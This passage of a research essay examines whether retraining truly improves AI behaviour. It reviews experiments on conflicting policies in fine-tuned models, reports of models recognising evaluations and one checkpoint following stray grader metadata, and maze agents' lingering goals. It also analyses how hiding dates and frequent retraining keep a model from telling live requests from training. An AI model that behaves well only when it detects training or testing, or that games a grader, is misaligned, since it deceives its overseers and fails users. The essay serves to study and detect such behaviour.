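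After fine-tuning on an equal mix of these examples, the model chose each name about half the time. The researchers then trained it with reinforcement learning on questions labelled A, rewarding only correct answers. After this training, the model answered as Alice almost every time. Its accuracy rose from 0.40 to 0.63 under A and fell from 0.40 to 0 under B. When they trained the model on B instead, it answered as Bob and failed under A.

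Training on A harmed performance on B because the model chose a name first and used the same choice under both labels. Reinforcement learning made "Alice" more likely everywhere, and Alice refuses questions labelled B. A loss of knowledge can't explain the result, because the questions under the two labels were identical. The accuracy of 0.63 under A is also close to the 0.65 that the original model scored before any of this training.

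The starting accuracy of 0.40 is surprising, because accuracy under A should have doubled if the share of Alice's answers roughly doubled. The researchers measured accuracy by always taking the model's most probable next token, which exaggerates small leads of one policy over the other. In preliminary tests with ordinary random sampling, accuracy did double, from 0.30 to 0.60.

### Six task labels and twenty policies

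The second experiment used six labels, A to F, and twenty policies, one for each possible set of three labels to answer under. Only the policy ADF has the model answer under all three of A, D and F. Training on those three labels raised the model's chance of following ADF to nearly 1, so accuracy under B, C and E fell to zero.

The choice of policies makes this result nearly inevitable, because each label added to training reduces the share of surviving policies that answer under B. If all twenty policies start with equal weight, that share starts at 50%. Ten policies answer under A, and four of those (40%) also answer under B. Four policies answer under both A and D, and one of those (25%) also answers under B. None of the policies that answer under A, D and F also answers under B.

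If the mixture had instead contained a policy for every combination of the six labels, eight policies would have earned full reward on A, D and F, and four of those would also have answered under B. With equal starting weights, performance under B would have stayed at half. The experiment therefore shows that broader training can worsen performance on untrained tasks, but the harm comes from a built-in trade-off, in which a policy that answers under one label has to refuse under another. It is not obvious why ordinary training would produce such a trade-off between Python and leases.

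### Three cutoff years and two updates

The third experiment used years as labels and had three policies, each of which answered questions up to the year in its name. Barzdukas and colleagues fine-tuned the model on a mix of 80% Cutoff-2024, 15% Cutoff-2025 and 5% Cutoff-2026 to imitate a model trained mostly on older data. The table shows which policy led before and after each round of retraining.

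| Stage | Leading policy | How often the model selected it | Accuracy on 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| After fine-tuning | Cutoff-2024 | 78% | 0% |
| After training on 2025 | Cutoff-2025 | 81% | 0% |
| After training on 2026 | Cutoff-2026 | 96% | 0% |

In the first update, Cutoff-2026 received the same reward as Cutoff-2025 because it also answers questions from 2025. If the model had moved to Cutoff-2026 straight away, it would have been ready for the following year's questions.

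Amplification explains why it didn't. Suppose for simplicity that an answering policy gets a reward of 1 and a refusing policy gets 0. At the start, R is 0.15 + 0.05 = 0.20. The logit of Cutoff-2025 rises at a rate of 0.15 × 0.8 = 0.12, and that of Cutoff-2026 at 0.05 × 0.8 = 0.04. Cutoff-2025 begins with three times the weight of Cutoff-2026, and the ratio grows during training. In the idealised mixture, the ratio is about eleven by the time Cutoff-2025 reaches 81%.

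If the ratio had stayed at three to one, Cutoff-2025 could not have exceeded 75%. The observed 81% is therefore evidence of amplification in the real model, but it is weak evidence because fine-tuning did not reproduce the intended mix exactly, and a slightly different starting ratio would also explain the result.

The second update needs no such explanation, since only Cutoff-2026 answers questions from 2026, and concentration alone favours it.

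### What the mixtures left out

Since every policy in the third experiment refused questions from 2027, a fairer test would add a fourth policy, "Always", that answers in every year. Suppose it started at 10%, with Cutoff-2025 at 15% and Cutoff-2026 at 5%. In the first round, all three would earn full reward, and Cutoff-2025 would pull ahead. In the second round, Cutoff-2025 would earn nothing. Always would still be ahead of Cutoff-2026 and would win unless the first round had already reduced both to almost nothing. If Always won, the model would also answer questions from 2027.

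Retraining eliminates policies with a fixed cutoff one by one, but it never eliminates Always. This counts against the whack-a-mole hypothesis, at least if real models start with a reasonable tendency to work the same way whatever the date. Nobody has measured how strong that tendency is compared with tendencies that depend on the date.

The hypothesis, however, concerns the policy "answer if the task is no newer than those in training", whose cutoff moves as newer tasks are added to training. None of the policies in the experiment had a moving cutoff. When the developer begins training on tasks from 2026, this policy at first refuses them and earns less reward than Always. If the model quickly comes to treat 2026 tasks as familiar, the policy then earns full reward until the next round. Whether the policy survives depends on whether the model's beliefs about which tasks are in training change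 faster than its policy does. The experiment reproduces the behavior the hypothesis predicts, but doesn't test which of the two changes faster.

Barzdukas and colleagues tested several other possible weaknesses by changing one feature of the two-policy experiment at a time. The table shows percentage accuracy before and after reinforcement learning.

| Version | Questions used in training | Other questions |
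|---|---|---|
| Original, 1 billion parameters | 40 → 63 | 40 → 0 |
| Larger model, 27 billion parameters | 46 → 92 | 44 → 0 |
| Wrong answers instead of refusals | 40 → 65 | 40 → 15 |
| Two different question sets, no labels | 17 → 34 | 37 → 0 |
| Language of reasoning instead of names | 38 → 87 | 55 → 11 |

The version without labels used school science questions and reading-comprehension questions, which differed enough in content and format to separate the two groups. In the last version, one policy reasoned in English and the other in Chinese. Training under label B, where only the Chinese-reasoning policy answered, raised the share of Chinese reasoning under label A from 40% to 95%, although the reward never depended on language.

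These results make it unlikely that the effect depends on artificial labels, spoken names or a very small model. They don't address the larger problem that the researchers put the conflicting policies into the model themselves. The researchers also found it hard to combine the variations, and they needed several attempts at fine-tuning to get a reliable mixture in the version with two reasoning languages. Other researchers have built models to behave differently in training and deployment, and further training removes the difference in some of these models but not in others.

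### Models that recognise evaluations

If training changes what a model treats as familiar, ordinary models should get better at recognising training tasks and tests as training proceeds, and there is good evidence that they do. In *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, a post on OpenAI's alignment blog, Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026) studied models' reasoning about how a scenario is graded, rewarded or overseen. In o3 and newer models, this reasoning became more common during reinforcement learning aimed at capabilities, across alignment tests, capability tests and games.

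The talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* reports on a narrower measure, how often a model showed awareness that it was being evaluated. The rate rose from 2% to 20.6% between an early and a late checkpoint of one large reinforcement-learning run. Some of the alignment training applied to o3 at least doubled that model's rate. The o3 result is closer to the hypothesis, because training meant to improve behaviour also made the model more likely to recognise a test of that behaviour.

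These figures come partly from what models write in their reasoning, so they may miss recognition that a model doesn't write down. They may also overstate the change if later checkpoints write more about everything. Even when a model recognises a test, it might behave the same way as it would have otherwise.

Some models act on cues about grading. OpenAI describes a late checkpoint that was asked for a random odd number and returned 4. Stray metadata in the prompt had indicated that a grader rewarded even numbers. Schoen and Nitishinskaya write that awareness of being evaluated has already influenced the results of alignment tests.

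The natural evidence thus shows that training can make models better at recognising tests, and that models sometimes behave differently because of what they recognise. It does not cover the rest of the hypothesis, that training on a new kind of task improves behaviour there only because the model has started to recognise it. A developer could check this by testing two versions of a kind of task the model was not trained on, one as customers send it and one reworded to resemble the training suite. If adding a new suite to training improves behaviour only on the reworded versions of other tasks, the model has probably learned to recognise its training rather than to behave well more generally.

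### Goals that persist through later training

In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) studied how earlier training affects what an agent learns later. They trained agents in a maze to reach an object of a certain colour and shape, such as a red cross. They then trained some of the agents in a second stage with a different object. Afterwards, they put each agent in mazes with two objects, covering all 276 possible pairs, and recorded which object it reached first.

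The agents still pursued features of the first object after the second stage of training. An agent trained on a blue diamond and then on a cross kept a strong preference for blue objects and diamonds. If the two objects shared a feature, the second stage strengthened the preference for that feature and left the agent with only a weak preference for the new feature. For example, an agent trained on a red diamond and then on a red cross had a much weaker preference for crosses than an agent trained only on the red cross.

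Brown and Young explain this with a model in which each feature has a value, and training raises the combined value of the goal object's features only until it reaches a target. Suppose the target is 1, all values start at zero and the features are equally easy to learn. Training on a red diamond gives red and diamond 0.5 each. A red cross then starts the second stage at 0.5, so training on it adds only another 0.5, split equally between red and cross. Red ends at 0.75, diamond at 0.5 and cross at 0.25.

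When an agent clearly preferred one of two objects, the full model, which allows features to differ in strength and affect one another, correctly predicted the preference 88% of the time. A version that used only the last stage was right 77% of the time, and one that used both stages but not their order was right 87% of the time. Order therefore made little difference overall, although it mattered when the two objects shared a feature.

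This supports one part of the whack-a-mole hypothesis. New training can succeed on its own task while leaving older tendencies in place, and a behavior that already earns reward can keep a model from learning a new one. If the assistant's habit of making checks pass also earns reward on a new suite, training on that suite may strengthen the habit instead of teaching the assistant to do what the customer needs.

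This study doesn't support the idea that a model keeps a separate representation of training. The agents' preferences are a case of goal misgeneralisation, and nothing suggests that they distinguished training mazes from test mazes. Agents trained on more features also pursued more kinds of object, including ones they had not been trained on. The study used one network design, at most two stages of training and a single run for each agent, so it is weak evidence about language models that go through many stages.

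### Why hiding dates and retraining depend on each other

Suppose the coding assistant follows the moving-cutoff policy, so it works carefully on tasks that look no newer than its training tasks and sloppily on the rest. Let g be the time between the newest training task and a live request, and let δ be the assistant's date resolution, the smallest time difference it can detect. If g is greater than δ, the assistant can tell that the request is newer and works sloppily, so retraining helps only while g is no greater than δ. Each update moves the cutoff forward, but g grows again as time passes.

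If the training lag g is less than the date resolution δ, the assistant can't reliably distinguish live requests from its newest training tasks. Any sloppiness on live requests would then also appear in training, where it would lose reward if the grader can detect it. Retraining therefore removes a split based on dates only if g stays below δ.

In the earlier example of weekly updates, g is four days just after a release and eleven days just before the next. If δ is two weeks, the condition always holds. If δ is seven days, it fails for the last four days of each cycle, or about 57% of requests. Daily updates would fix this by keeping g between four and five days. But if prompts contain timestamps and δ is one day, the condition would fail even with hourly updates, because scoring, training and testing alone take four days.

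Hiding dates raises δ and frequent retraining lowers g, but neither is enough if there is too little of the other. Blurring dates by two weeks won't help if the company retrains the model only twice a year, and daily retraining won't help if every prompt states the date.

The condition is less precise than the formula makes it look. A model may sometimes detect a difference smaller than δ, and its resolution varies between tasks. For example, a bug report that names a function released yesterday immediately looks new, however well the developer has blurred the rest. Retraining may also improve a model's resolution, because training on last week's work gives the model more information about what was current then.

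The same reasoning applies to shift across tasks, except that a task added to training doesn't become unfamiliar again just because time passes. Adding leases to the training data may teach the assistant to be careful in general, or only to treat leases as familiar. If the company keeps applications for fishing permits out of training, testing the assistant on them would help show which has happened.

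A developer who retrains the assistant often can run a similar check over time, with almost no extra work, by scoring it on each new batch of tasks before training on that batch. If the assistant is becoming more careful in general, these first scores should rise from one batch to the next. If they stay low while scores on each batch rise after training, the training may be fixing only the kinds of tasks it covers. Low first scores could also mean that the tasks are getting harder or require new knowledge, so the developer should compare them with scores on the same tasks reworded to look older.
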